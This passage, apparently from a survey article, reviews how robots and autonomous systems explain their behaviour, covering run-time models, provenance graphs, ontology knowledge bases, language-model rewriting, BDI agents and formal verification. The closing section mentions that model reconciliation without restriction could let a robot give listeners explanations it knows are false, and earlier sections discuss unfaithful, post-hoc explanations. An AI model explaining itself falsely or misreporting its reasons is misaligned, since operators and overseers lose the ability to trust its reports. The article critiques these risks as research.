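Each arrow between two states can have a condition, called a guard, and an action. The state where the arrow starts may also have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that state. An engineer or a program extracts an explanation model by pairing every action with its guard and invariant, which become the reasons for the action.

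One example is a self-driving car at a junction. The car's automaton has four states: far away, crossing ahead, manoeuvre pending and on the crossing. Each car has a priority that rises the longer it waits. The car may prepare to enter only if it has the highest priority and its path is free. If another car announces an equal or higher priority, the automaton returns to its first state. An explanation model could therefore give another car's priority as the reason the car held back.

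The raw pairs need editing before most people can use them. Schwammberger and Klös first remove details unrelated to the topic, then those that a particular kind of user does not need. A passenger, for example, will not want the exact priorities that an engineer may want. Next, experts add reasons that the automaton lacks. The automaton may contain only the condition that a variable *b* must not exceed a constant *c*, when the real reason for braking is a traffic rule. Finally, while it runs, the system adjusts the model to individual users and to changes in its own behaviour.

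They do not implement the process, so it remains untested. One advantage of reusing a design model is that engineers may already have proved properties of it, as they did for the safety of the junction protocol. But the proof covers only the automaton, and the explanation is accurate only to the extent that the automaton matches the car's software.

An explanation model in MAB-EX also need not meet the third condition for a run-time model. Engineers can add the MAB-EX loop to an existing system as a separate layer, and the system may never use the explanation model to make decisions. Changing the explanation model would then change only what the system reports about itself. Its explanations would be post-hoc and open to Rudin's objection to using a second model to explain a first. The UX-1's metacontroller avoids this problem for changes of configuration because it chooses the configuration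 using the same entries that explain it.

### Questions about the past

A run-time model describes the present, so updating it erases evidence of what happened earlier. After the UX-1 recovers from a fault, the metacontroller clears the error from the objective and the function grounding. When the robot stops moving forward and starts to climb, the metacontroller deletes the old objective. An investigator who examined the model an hour later would see that T0 had failed, but not when it failed or how the robot responded.

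ROSA keeps part of this history. It stores every plan for changing the configuration with its start time, end time and result, and users can retrieve them all. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (Aguado, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious store, narratively enabled episodic memories. These contain raw sensor data, motor commands and perceived events, with labels for what the robot was doing at the time and why.

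In *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Parra Ullauri (2022) stores run-time models in temporal graph databases. A graph database represents things as points and their relationships as links, and a temporal one also keeps earlier versions of both. A user could query it to find when the UX-1 last moved forward on four thrusters and which entries changed just before the vehicle stopped doing so.

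Storing changes takes much less space than storing copies. If the UX-1 saved its whole model ten times a second, it would produce almost 1,700 copies during its 168.7-second trip. The failure of T0 and the switch that followed altered only about ten entries. For systems with more to record, Parra Ullauri adds a filter that stores only the events that match particular patterns. This saves space, but somebody has to decide in advance which patterns will matter, and an accident may involve a pattern nobody anticipated.

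Parra Ullauri describes four increasingly ambitious uses for such histories. A system can use them to explain its behaviour afterwards, to explain it during operation, to let people guide its decisions, or to make better decisions by itself. The thesis tests the first three. In one simulation, when a user acted to raise the priority of one of the system's requirements, the system displayed a written explanation before it adapted.

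A history of changes shows the order of events but not their causes. Suppose that in SUAVE a thruster fails just as the water turns cloudy, and a second later the robot starts to recover the thruster and searches closer to the seabed. Both events come before both reactions in the history, so an investigator could not tell from the order alone which event led to which reaction.

A provenance graph records what went into each result, so it can show which information led to which action. PROV, a standard vocabulary for such graphs that the web standards body W3C published in 2013, distinguishes entities (such as a sensor reading), activities (such as a planning step) and agents (the people or programs responsible). The graph would link the recovery to a planning step that used the thruster's status, and the lower search path to a step that used the visibility reading. Someone asking why the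 robot went lower could follow the links back to the cloudy water. The links are reliable only if the software that writes them records what each step actually used, rather than everything available to it.

### When the model and the machine disagree

Suppose weeds jam thruster T0 but the observer does not detect the fault. The model still lists T0 as working, so the metacontroller keeps the four-thruster design. The robot veers because the thrusters on one side now push harder than those on the other. If the operator asks which thrusters the robot is using and why, the program will report that it is using all four because all four work. This correctly explains why the metacontroller kept the design, but it misstates the robot's condition.

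If the observer does report the failure but the new matrix never reaches the controller, the model shows three thrusters in use while the controller still sends commands to all four. The explanation is then unfaithful, because the decision it describes did not produce the movement the operator sees. ROSA partly protects against this because the component that carries out a change reports the result to the knowledge base.

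An explanation drawn from the model is accurate about the machine only if the model reflects the machine's actual state, and it gives the real cause of the behaviour only if the machine acts on the model. An operator who sees only the explanation cannot tell when either condition fails.

A system's reasoning can also leave its model out of date. The UX-1 uses a rule language in which rules can add conclusions but never withdraw them. With these rules alone, an objective marked as in error would keep that status even after the robot had solved the problem. Aguado and colleagues wrote extra code to reset the status, a solution they call "not optimal".

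The fixed part of the model can also become outdated, because it is in effect a design document inside the run-time model. If a technician rearranged the thrusters and forgot to update the designs, the metacontroller would keep planning for the old layout, and no observer would report a fault. Explanation models derived from a specification have the same weakness after a software update, which is why Schwammberger and Klös want the system to revise them during operation.

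Comparing predictions with measurements is one way to detect drift. TOMASys allows this because it stores both expected and measured quality attributes. In SUAVE, a rule reports an error when the measured visibility falls below the level expected for the current search design. The UX-1's model records performance only as "high" or "low", depending on how many thrusters the design uses, so it could not reveal a jammed thruster, though comparing expected and actual speed might.

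Both experiments leave failure detection largely untested. In SUAVE, the same program generates and reports the thruster failures, and in the UX-1 study the experimenters triggered the failures in simulation. The results show that the software responds sensibly to a correct report, but not how often it would receive one in a real mine.

### How far the field has got

Beyer and colleagues chose 105 studies from 507 search results. Of these, 24 met their definition of self-explainability, and they placed those 24 on their scale from 0 to 5, where each level includes the abilities of the levels below it.

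| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that counts as an explanation |
| 1 | Provide access to an explanation of its behaviour while it runs |
| 2 | Recognise behaviour that needs explaining and explain it unprompted |
| 3 | Adapt explanations to different groups, such as users and engineers |
| 4 | Adjust explanations to individual needs and elaborate on request |
| 5 | Explain all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone concerned |

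No system built so far goes beyond level 2. According to the review's summary table, 11 of the 24 approaches exist only as concepts. Of the other 13, eight reach level 1 and five reach level 2. Several of these 13 are early trials, including one on a model car. One of the five at level 2 ran in a driving simulator and displayed an explanation whenever an event required one.

Every approach at level 3 or above is a plan. The review's text describes MAB-EX as the only approach that would reach level 4 if fully built, but its table puts MAB-EX at level 3 and only another design at level 4.

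The UX-1 would reach level 1 at most. Its model contains the information an explanation needs, but no part of the robot turns that information into an answer. Beyer and colleagues consider this remaining step small for systems that already reason about themselves, as the UX-1 does, or that log their own history. The thruster example supports them on the content of an explanation, since one sentence covers the whole chain of rules. Level 2 depends on recognising that an operator is puzzled, and by what, which is likely to be harder.

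The review also found no agreed way to evaluate self-explanations. Some researchers measure whether an explanation matches the system's behaviour, others whether it is readable or helps people finish a task. Many prefer scores that can be computed automatically, because studies with users take time and money. Better evaluation was the most common goal for future work, named in 22 of the 105 publications. None of the work on self-explaining systems tested robustness, so nobody yet knows how much these systems' explanations would change if a sensor reading were slightly off.

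## Knowledge bases that can give reasons

The UX-1's model of itself is a small knowledge base, a set of facts and rules in a formal language that a program can use to derive further facts. If one thruster fails, the program can use the 13 general rules to work out which ways the robot can still move. Other robots use the same technique to reason about objects, people and tasks. A program that reasons this way can also list the facts and rules it used, so the technique appeals to anyone who wants explanations.

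### A tray with a full compartment

Facts need a fixed vocabulary, which an ontology supplies. *A review and comparison of ontology-based approaches to robot autonomy* (Olivares-Alarcos, Beßler and colleagues, 2019) lists what an ontology contains: individuals (such as compartment 3), classes (such as compartments in general), functions and relations that link individuals (such as being part of a tray), and axioms, which state what is true of them. A shared vocabulary also lets engineers reuse knowledge. They can write "grasp objects by their handles" once and load it into many robots, if all the programs use "handle" in the same sense.

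*OCRA* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2022) presents an ontology for robots that work alongside people and describes a test in which a robot arm and a person filled a tray with tokens. The robot was heading for compartment 19 when the person filled it, so the robot went to compartment 4 instead.

In a simplified version, the robot is heading for compartment 3. The knowledge base contains the goal of a full tray, the current plan, and two facts from the sensors: compartment 3 has room for no more tokens and compartment 4 has room for one. It also has four rules:

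1. A compartment with no room is full.
2. Any plan to put a token in a full compartment is forbidden.
3. Any plan to put a token in a compartment with room is permitted.
4. If the current plan is forbidden and a permitted plan serves the same goal, the robot switches to the permitted plan.

| Step | New fact | What it follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compartment 3 is full | No room in compartment 3, rule 1 |
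| 2 | The plan for compartment 3 is forbidden | Step 1, rule 2 |
| 3 | The plan for compartment 4 is permitted | Room in compartment 4, rule 3 |
| 4 | The robot switches to compartment 4 | Steps 2 and 3, the shared goal, rule 4 |

If the person asks, "Why 4 and not 3?", a program can work back from step 4 and answer, "Compartment 3 is full, and the robot must not fill a full compartment. Compartment 4 has room." The answer leaves out the goal of filling the tray, because that goal is a reason to use either compartment.

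The person can check each fact in this answer against the tray. An engineer can also apply the same test as for the UX-1's thrusters, by changing the entry for compartment 3 to show that the compartment has room and checking whether the robot keeps its original plan.

The same derivation cannot explain why the program chose compartment 4 and not 5. If compartment 5 also has room, the rules permit both, so something other than the rules determined the choice. Perhaps the program searched the compartments in a certain order and stopped at the first free one. That would be a true answer, but the program can give it only if an engineer has set it up to record the search.

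In the experiment, the knowledge base returned the cause of the change (compartment 19 was full), the old plan, the new plan and the goal both plans shared. However, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues had entered the facts of each situation into it before querying it. The answers show that the ontology can express the reason for a change of plan, but not that the robot's controller used that reason.

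The version of OCRA for robots also leaves out some detail. The original uses first-order logic, which is very expressive but does not guarantee that a program can answer every query. The robot version uses OWL DL, a restricted form of the Web Ontology Language (OWL) that does guarantee an answer but cannot directly express a relation between three things. The original relates two plans to the situation that makes one of them better, while the robot version can relate only the two plans. To explain why the new plan is better, a program has to find the situation elsewhere in the knowledge base.

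### An aisle with nobody on record

A warehouse robot reaches an aisle, and its knowledge base has no record of a person there. Whether the robot should drive in depends on how its software treats missing facts.

Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, treats a statement that the program cannot derive as false (the closed-world assumption), whereas OWL treats it as unknown (the open-world assumption). In their survey of ontologies for robots, Aguado and colleagues call this the main difference between the two languages.

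Suppose the robot has a rule to enter only if the aisle is empty, and it finds no record of anybody there. With the closed-world assumption, it drives in and explains that nobody is in the aisle. That overstates the evidence, because a worker who stepped in behind a shelf could be missing from the record. With the open-world assumption, the robot waits and explains that it has not established whether the aisle is empty.

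The second robot can move only after a sensor scans the aisle and the software stores an explicit negative fact, such as "no person was in the aisle during the past second". The current version of OWL allows such facts. The robot can then explain its decision by citing an observation, which the worker's supervisor could later compare with the camera images.

The open-world assumption alone does not make a robot cautious. If an engineer writes a rule telling the robot to stay out of an aisle when somebody is in it, a person the robot does not know about will not trigger the rule.

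| Rule | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Enter only if the aisle is empty | Enters, because "nobody is in the aisle" | Waits, because "it is unknown whether the aisle is empty" |
| Stay out if somebody is in the aisle | Enters, because "nobody is in the aisle" | Enters, because "no known fact requires staying out" |

The closed-world assumption is reasonable when the record is complete. In the OCRA experiment, the tray sat on a board that detected tokens by radio tag, so if the record showed no token in a compartment, that was good evidence the compartment was empty. The assumption is less reliable in most warehouses, which lack sensors covering every part of every aisle.

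Robots often combine OWL and Prolog. KnowRob, a widely used knowledge base for robots, loads OWL ontologies into a store built with Prolog. An engineer who reads only the ontology might expect a missing fact to count as unknown, while a Prolog rule in the same system treats it as false. An accurate explanation therefore has to distinguish "there is nobody there" from "there is no record of anybody there".

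### What MYCIN left out

Researchers built programs that could explain their reasoning long before they applied the idea to robots. MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to identify serious bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. When the program prompted a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules that had led to a conclusion.

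William Clancey, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that they left out much of what a student needs. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A trace of the program's reasoning would include the child's age and the rule, but not the fact that the drug accumulates in growing teeth and discolours them, because MYCIN could follow the rule without that information and nobody had entered it. A doctor who knows the reason can also judge when to break the rule, for example if no other drug would save the child's life.

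Clancey found other knowledge hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism. The trace showed both conditions but not the linking assumption that children are rarely alcoholics.

William Swartout described the same gap in an article on XPLAIN, also published in 1983. He was working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He argued that translating such a program's steps into English can show what it did but not why that was reasonable. His solution was a second program that wrote the adviser from a model of medical causes and a set of treatment principles, and recorded how it derived each part. The adviser could then explain that it was checking the patient's calcium because high calcium, like too much digitalis, can cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

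The tray robot's answer has the same weakness as MYCIN's. It cites a rule against filling full compartments but doesn't explain what the rule prevents, such as a second token jamming the arm. An accident investigator often needs this kind of reason, though a factory worker hardly does. A rule trace from the Uber car in Tempe might have read, "Emergency detected, so wait one second before braking." It would have left out the reason for the delay, which was Uber's fear of false alarms.

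Engineers can add justifications to a knowledge base as further facts, but each justification can itself be questioned, so they have to stop somewhere. Swartout's method makes justifications easier to keep accurate because they come from the same source as the program. If engineers write justifications separately, they can change a rule and forget to update its justification.

MYCIN could display its rules to explain its advice, and expert judges in one evaluation rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious disease specialists. It still never entered routine use in hospitals. Doctors had practical reasons to avoid it, including the long sessions of typed questions and answers. Its history does not show how much the explanations helped.

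### KnowRob and stories about the past

A robot's control program can query KnowRob during a task, for example about how to pick up the object in front of it. Aguado and colleagues reviewed 20 frameworks that use ontologies in robots and consider KnowRob the best documented and most influential. Its second generation can combine logical rules with simulated physics, though this risks making its reasoning inconsistent or slow.

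KnowRob also stores narratively enabled episodic memories, which are labelled records of a robot's past activity. Olivares-Alarcos, Andriella and colleagues explain in *Robot explanatory narratives of collaborative and adaptive experiences* that each memory has two linked layers. One holds low-level data, such as images, forces and object positions, and the other describes the episode's tasks, goals and effects in the ontology's vocabulary. Each description can include the time interval in which it was true, so the answer to a question about last Tuesday does not depend on the current state of the knowledge base.

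They wrote a program that turns the second layer into text. It finds the events in a chosen period, collects facts about them, groups the facts by subject and joins them into sentences. Users can choose from three levels of detail. At the first, the program states only the kind of event. The second adds everything directly related to the event, such as its participants and plan. The third adds facts about those participants and that plan.

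In one of the 12 events in their experiment, a person leaves the tray while the robot carries on alone. The most detailed narrative begins, "'Event 15' (not) is a type of 'Collaboration'", and then lists the human as not taking part. Without these explicit negative facts, a reader could not tell whether the person had left or the software had failed to record the person. The reader still has to work out that the first fact follows from the second, because OCRA defines a collaboration as an event in which at least two agents carry out a shared plan.

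Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues created this memory themselves by filming the events and entering the facts by hand to make sure they were correct. The narratives can therefore describe what happened accurately, but they are not evidence that a robot can record its own reasons.

Thirty people, in three groups of ten, watched the video with narratives after each event and imagined that it was training for work with the robot. Each group saw a different level of detail. All three groups rated the usefulness of the information above 6.5 out of 10 on average, with the middle level slightly ahead. Five of the ten people with the least detail said the narratives greatly helped to prepare them, compared with seven at the middle level and eight with the most. However, seven of the ten who read the longest version would have preferred a summary. The groups are too small for these differences to mean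 much. No group watched the video without narratives, so the study measures what people thought of the text, not how well it prepared them.

### Tea or cola

*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) extends OCRA so that a robot can compare two workable plans and describe how they differ. In the paper's example, a person says "bring me a drink", and the robot can fetch either tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge, which is further away.

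| Plan | Tasks | Cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring tea | 6 | 27 | 27 seconds |
| Bring cola | 8 | 59 | 59 seconds |

The rules first compare the plans on each measure, treating a lower number as better. For instance, they derive that the tea plan is cheaper because its cost is 27 and the other plan's is 59. Another rule derives that one plan is better than another if it has the lower number on every measure. The tea plan does, so this rule adds the fact that it is the better plan to the knowledge base. If one plan were cheaper and the other faster, the rules would not derive that either was better, though users can write their own rules to give some measures more weight.

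A program that chooses between a robot's plans by comparing them can give that comparison as its reason. An algorithm called ACXON produces the explanation by collecting the facts about both plans and removing those they share. An earlier method described each plan in full and left the reader to find the differences. On several planning problems, ACXON used fewer facts, so its explanations took less time to communicate.

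The example also shows that a sound derivation may have little to do with what the person wanted. "Better" here means fewer tasks, lower cost and less time. Cost and time are the same number in this case, so only two distinct measures support the choice. None of them reflects whether the person likes tea. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that the robot could present the comparison and let the person overrule it, which seems a better use of the explanation than defending a choice already made.

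### Asking a language model to shorten the account

ACXON's texts are still hard to read. One includes the clause "'Plan X' has cost 'Plan X cost'", with a matching clause for Plan Y, and gives the actual costs only several sentences later. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, February 2026) presents a system that passes ACXON's texts to a language model for rewriting.

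A robot arm with a camera checked trays of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives and left any case it was unsure about for a person to inspect. The researchers recorded 18 runs with one person, varying how confident the robot had to be and the order in which the person worked. For each run they calculated the number of inspections, the total time and a "cost", defined as the number of times the robot was unsure.

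The system also labels each run as typical or atypical. For each measure, it sorts the 18 values and finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of them, or 13 values. A value inside that range is typical, and a run is typical only if all three of its values are.

Comparing each of the 18 runs with every other gives 153 pairs. ACXON generated narratives for each pair at three levels of detail. An open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters then rewrote them, with instructions to make the text shorter and simpler while keeping the meaning.

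| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 18.7 | 87 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 741.7 | 104.7 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,788.6 | 131.8 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

The readability score, Flesch Reading Ease, is higher for texts with shorter words and sentences. At 150 words a minute, a robot would need about 12 minutes to read the average third-level narrative aloud, and less than a minute to read the rewritten version. When the researchers asked the model to shorten its texts again, the third-level texts fell from 121 words to 61.

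These are large gains in length and style, but the similarity score is weak evidence that the new text is true. It compares how often each word occurs in the two versions, ignoring common words such as "the". "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so they would get a perfect score of 1 although one contradicts the other. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the rewriting preserved semantic accuracy. Counting the false statements in a sample of the 459 texts would have been a better test.

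They read through the texts for anything unexpected and found one bad failure. For that pair, the model turned a 4,876-word narrative into a 941-word list. The list covered almost every difference but scored −147 for readability, far worse than the original's −18.

Because a neural network rewrites the derivation, the text is clearer, but readers can no longer assume that every statement in it follows from the knowledge base. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the original and letting readers look up the facts behind a sentence. Each explanation also took roughly 10 to 20 seconds on a desktop computer, which is a drawback in conversation.

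### "Please open the cabinet"

A robot that announces "no route found" gives a correct but unhelpful explanation. In *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (June 2026), Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic want the robot to name a change that would let it continue. Their example is a robot librarian on its way to fetch a book, with a closed cabinet and a chair in front of it.

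The robot's ontology lists nearby objects and their affordances, or what someone can do with them. A door can be opened, a chair can be moved and a person can step aside. The program calculates the path cost of the best route as things stand, then recalculates it with one change at a time, such as an open cabinet. The value of a change is the reduction in path cost, plus a large fixed bonus if the change creates a route where there was none. If opening the cabinet clears the way and moving the chair does not, the robot asks someone to open the cabinet.

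In the simulation, a route's penalty rises by 5 for passing a closed door, 8 for passing a person and 1 for a clear space. On a route with one of each, opening the door would reduce the penalty by 4 and having the person step aside would reduce it by 7. The robot would therefore mention the person first, if no detour had a lower total penalty.

This method searches for a fact that would have led to a different decision, whereas the tray robot's derivation traces the facts that led to the decision it made. A passer-by can act on such an explanation without understanding how the robot plans its route.

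Halilovic and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 computer-generated grid worlds, of which 18.9% contained a change that would help on the direct route. In these, an average of 77.5% of the method's top two suggestions were relevant, compared with 60.6% for a simpler method that considered only how close objects were to the route. The method also found 92.9% of the relevant changes, compared with 82.2% for the simpler one. With eight extra irrelevant objects in each world, 87.7% of the method's top suggestions were relevant, while the simpler method's share fell to 56.9%.

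The comparison favours the new method because it calculates almost directly what the test counts as relevant. The simulation also assumed that the robot identified every object correctly and that anything listed as openable would open, though a real cabinet may be locked.

Considering one change at a time also misses solutions that require several changes together. If two chairs block the only route, moving either one alone leaves the robot stuck, so both changes score zero and the robot has nothing to suggest. Testing pairs of changes would solve this case, but with ten possible changes, the program would have to plan 45 more routes.

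### Answers for operators

Aguado and colleagues conclude that most of the 20 frameworks they reviewed offer explainability "at least in a shallow form", because people can query the knowledge base. How much users, often robot operators, learn depends on how well they understand the answers. The researchers call for ontologies closer to how people in general think, so that a wider range of users can follow the explanations.

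It also finds that most frameworks contain no explicit engineering knowledge about the robot itself, such as its components, its design requirements and the alternatives. Clancey's complaint applies here too, since the reasons for many rules lie in that knowledge. Frameworks also commonly omit what the user expects from the robot, such as a required level of safety. Without this information, a knowledge base can explain why the robot did something but can't show whether the result was good enough.

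The survey dates from 2024, and later systems have dealt with part of the criticism. The language model's versions are far easier to read, but one still includes the phrase "costs 3" to describe a plan. An operator may know this means the robot was in doubt three times, but a visitor to the factory would probably think of money. The request to open a cabinet needs no such background, so it is the most promising of these explanations for the public.

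No study has yet tested either of the 2026 systems with a human audience. Thirty people rated the earlier narratives, but 28 of them had a background in engineering, artificial intelligence or robotics.

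## How an agent answers "why" and "why not"

When a robot asks a passer-by to open a cabinet, the passer-by learns what is blocking the robot, but not what it was trying to do or why it chose this route over another. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that also store these goals and reasons. The three terms refer to kinds of entry in the program's memory and do not imply that the machine has a mind.

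Beliefs are statements the agent currently treats as true, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Engineers also write a library of plans, each with an event that triggers it and conditions that must hold before it can run.

In each cycle, the agent turns new sensor data into beliefs, finds the plans they trigger, discards any whose conditions do not hold, commits to one of the rest and carries out that plan's next step. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a log typically records the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions, and a program searches it for those that explain a particular action.

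### Six reasons to fetch a staff card

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get coffee from the kitchen with a staff card (its own or a colleague's), from the machine in Ann's office if she is there, or from a shop if it pays. In the example, both cards are available, the agent has money and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

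If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the method finds six reasons, but only two of them answer why it fetched that card instead of a colleague's.

| Reason | Type | In the answer to "instead of a colleague's"? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
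| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Preference | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | No |

The agent would have gone to the kitchen with either card, so the method drops the four reasons that only explain the choice of kitchen. Naming an alternative does not always shorten the answer this much. If the person asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, Winikoff's rules keep all six reasons, including the preference between cards, which has nothing to do with the shop. But in 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, contrastive answers were usually much shorter than full explanations. The median length of a contrastive answer hardly grew as full explanations went beyond ten reasons.

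The preferences are weaker reasons than they look because the method, in its basic form, infers them from the agent's choice. If the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, the method concludes that it preferred the kitchen. If the program takes the first plan in its list that can run, the stated preference only repeats what the agent did. Engineers can avoid this by marking choices that the program makes in a fixed order, or by recording what makes one option better, such as price or quality.

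A contrastive answer also fails if it addresses the wrong alternative. Winikoff asked 104 people to compare full and contrastive answers in six scenarios. They tended to prefer the contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full answer in two others, including one where a robot flipped a pancake. The contrastive answer there explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that participants had never thought of tossing it. The simplest remedy is to let the person asking name the alternative.

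### One executive for the whole robot

A program can find reasons in a log only if the system recorded them. ROSA captures much of this information by having its components exchange data only through the knowledge base. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a similar approach for a whole robot, in which all information passes through a "central executive". The article, which they wrote in 2022 and posted online in June 2026, describes a design they had not yet built.

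The executive has two parts. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. An explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, the plan it chose and what triggered that plan. Other components may still communicate directly to avoid delays, provided the executive receives the same information at the same time. Luckcuck and colleagues compare this design to Winfield and Jirotka's ethical black box, except that the explainer sits beside the decision-maker and can query it.

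One example is a wheeled rover in a storage facility for steel drums of low-level radioactive waste. The rover visits a series of waypoints and measures the radiation at each. It must keep a set distance from the drums and, where possible, avoid high-radiation areas.

### "Why did you go to C instead of B?"

The rover sets off from waypoint A towards B, detects something in the way and goes to C. A simplified log might contain five entries:

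1. Intention: go to B.
2. Sensor data: an object ahead.
3. Belief: there is an obstacle between A and B.
4. Decision: abandon the plan for B, because the rover must not hit obstacles.
5. Intention: go to C.

When the operator asks about the change, the explainer starts at the fifth entry and works backwards. The new intention followed from abandoning B, which followed from the belief about an obstacle, which came from the sensor data. The explainer can answer that there is an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not collide with it. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the supposed obstacle so the operator can check whether it is real.

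### "Why can't you go to X?"

Before the rover enters the store, a nuclear inspector may want to know that it will not choose to break a safety rule. She might ask why it can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The log doesn't contain the answer, because the rover has never tried to go there.

Luckcuck and colleagues propose a "dry run", in which the explainer finds the plan that matches the request and has the agent evaluate it without moving the rover. The agent checks the plan's conditions against its current beliefs and finds that the required distance from the drums is not met. The explainer then reports that, according to the map, X is closer to a drum than the rover may go. Engineers would probably have to modify an existing agent to allow this, because an agent normally starts to carry out any acceptable instruction it receives.

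The two kinds of question roughly match levels 3 and 4 for users in the draft of IEEE 7001. The second kind is harder to answer well. If X is also behind a locked door, an agent that stops at the first failed condition will report only the drum, and the inspector may conclude that moving the drum would clear the way. The radiation rule causes a different problem because it applies only if the rover has another option. Asked about a waypoint in a high-radiation area, the agent might find nothing that forbids the trip, even though the rover would almost always go elsewhere. An accurate answer has to distinguish actions the rover can't take from those it avoids when it has another option.

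A dry run also tests only one request against the agent's current beliefs. If the inspector tries 200 waypoints and the agent refuses all the dangerous ones, she still does not know what it would do after a map update.

### What a proof covers

A model checker is a program that explores every way another program can run and looks for a case that breaks a stated rule, so it can cover combinations of beliefs that no inspector would think to try. AJPF, a model checker for BDI agents, examines the code the robot will actually use. It runs before deployment, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

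In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used AJPF to check an agent that supervises a nuclear inspection robot. An ordinary navigation program drives the robot, and the agent's only plan is to stop it if a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They verified that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes the robot has stopped.

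This guarantee is much weaker than it may sound. The safety requirement was to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot handle explicit time limits, so the property uses "eventually", which sets no deadline. The property also covers only what the agent believes, rather than whether the vehicle has stopped. The agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the stop command, without waiting for a speed reading, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed. The test environment printed in the paper randomly supplies the belief "stopped" but never "too close". If the complete environment is the same, the property holds trivially, because the dangerous situation never occurs.

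Benjumea and colleagues covered some of these gaps in other ways. They proved that a stop request replaces every driving command with a speed of zero, although the proof applies to a simplified model of that software, not to the Python code on the robot. In the laboratory, they put cones and barrels in the robot's way, sometimes while it was moving, and it stopped every time.

An inspector needs to know exactly which properties the researchers proved. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating such properties from logic into ordinary language so that people without formal training can check them against the requirements. Here, a translation would at least show the inspector the words "eventually" and "believes".

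A proof that the rover never chooses a waypoint near a drum would cover every situation in the model, but it wouldn't explain why the rover turned back this morning. The operator would need the explainer's answer for that, but it gives no assurance about the rover's later decisions.

Checking every case also becomes impractical as agents grow, because the possible combinations of beliefs multiply. According to *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), this growth can make model checking as intractable as thorough testing, particularly with several agents. The paper proposes using proof assistants, programs that help people write general mathematical proofs and check each step. A general proof removes the need to go through the cases one by one, but somebody has to construct it.

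### The smallest correction

A true answer can still puzzle a listener who has the wrong idea of how the robot works. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call an explanation that considers only the robot's own model a "soliloquy". They propose comparing the robot's model with the listener's and looking for the smallest correction to the listener's model that would make the robot's plan the best one according to that model too.

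One example is the Fetch, a one-armed robot that has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically, so the plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move and put the block down. The listener knows none of this, so the tucking looks like a waste of time.

| What the listener believes | Best plan in her view |
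|---|---|
| Moving needs no preparation | Pick up, move, put down |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking does not lower the torso | Pick up, tuck, lower torso, move, put down |
| The same, but tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down |

Correcting the listener's belief about the arm, by telling her that moving requires it to be tucked, is enough to take her from the first row to the second. But if she later learns that the torso must also be down, she reaches the third row, where the plan seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, the smallest one that no further true correction can undermine. Here it consists of two facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

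With only those two facts, the listener could still replace tucking the arm with lowering the torso, which takes the same number of steps. The method allows this because it requires only that no other plan looks better. If she asks, "Why tuck the arm instead of just lowering the torso?", she still needs the first correction.

The method works best when only a few of the errors matter. In four block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten places, the smallest explanations contained two or three corrections, and the more durable kind contained three to five. Finding them can be slow. For one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

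A greater difficulty is that the robot needs to know what the listener believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the listener's model in the same format as its own. A real robot would have to guess, and a wrong guess would lead it to correct an error the listener never made. There may also be more than one smallest correction. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

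The search must also be limited to corrections that match the robot's model. Without this restriction, the robot could tell the listener anything that made its plan look sensible, including, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, explanations it "knows are not true".

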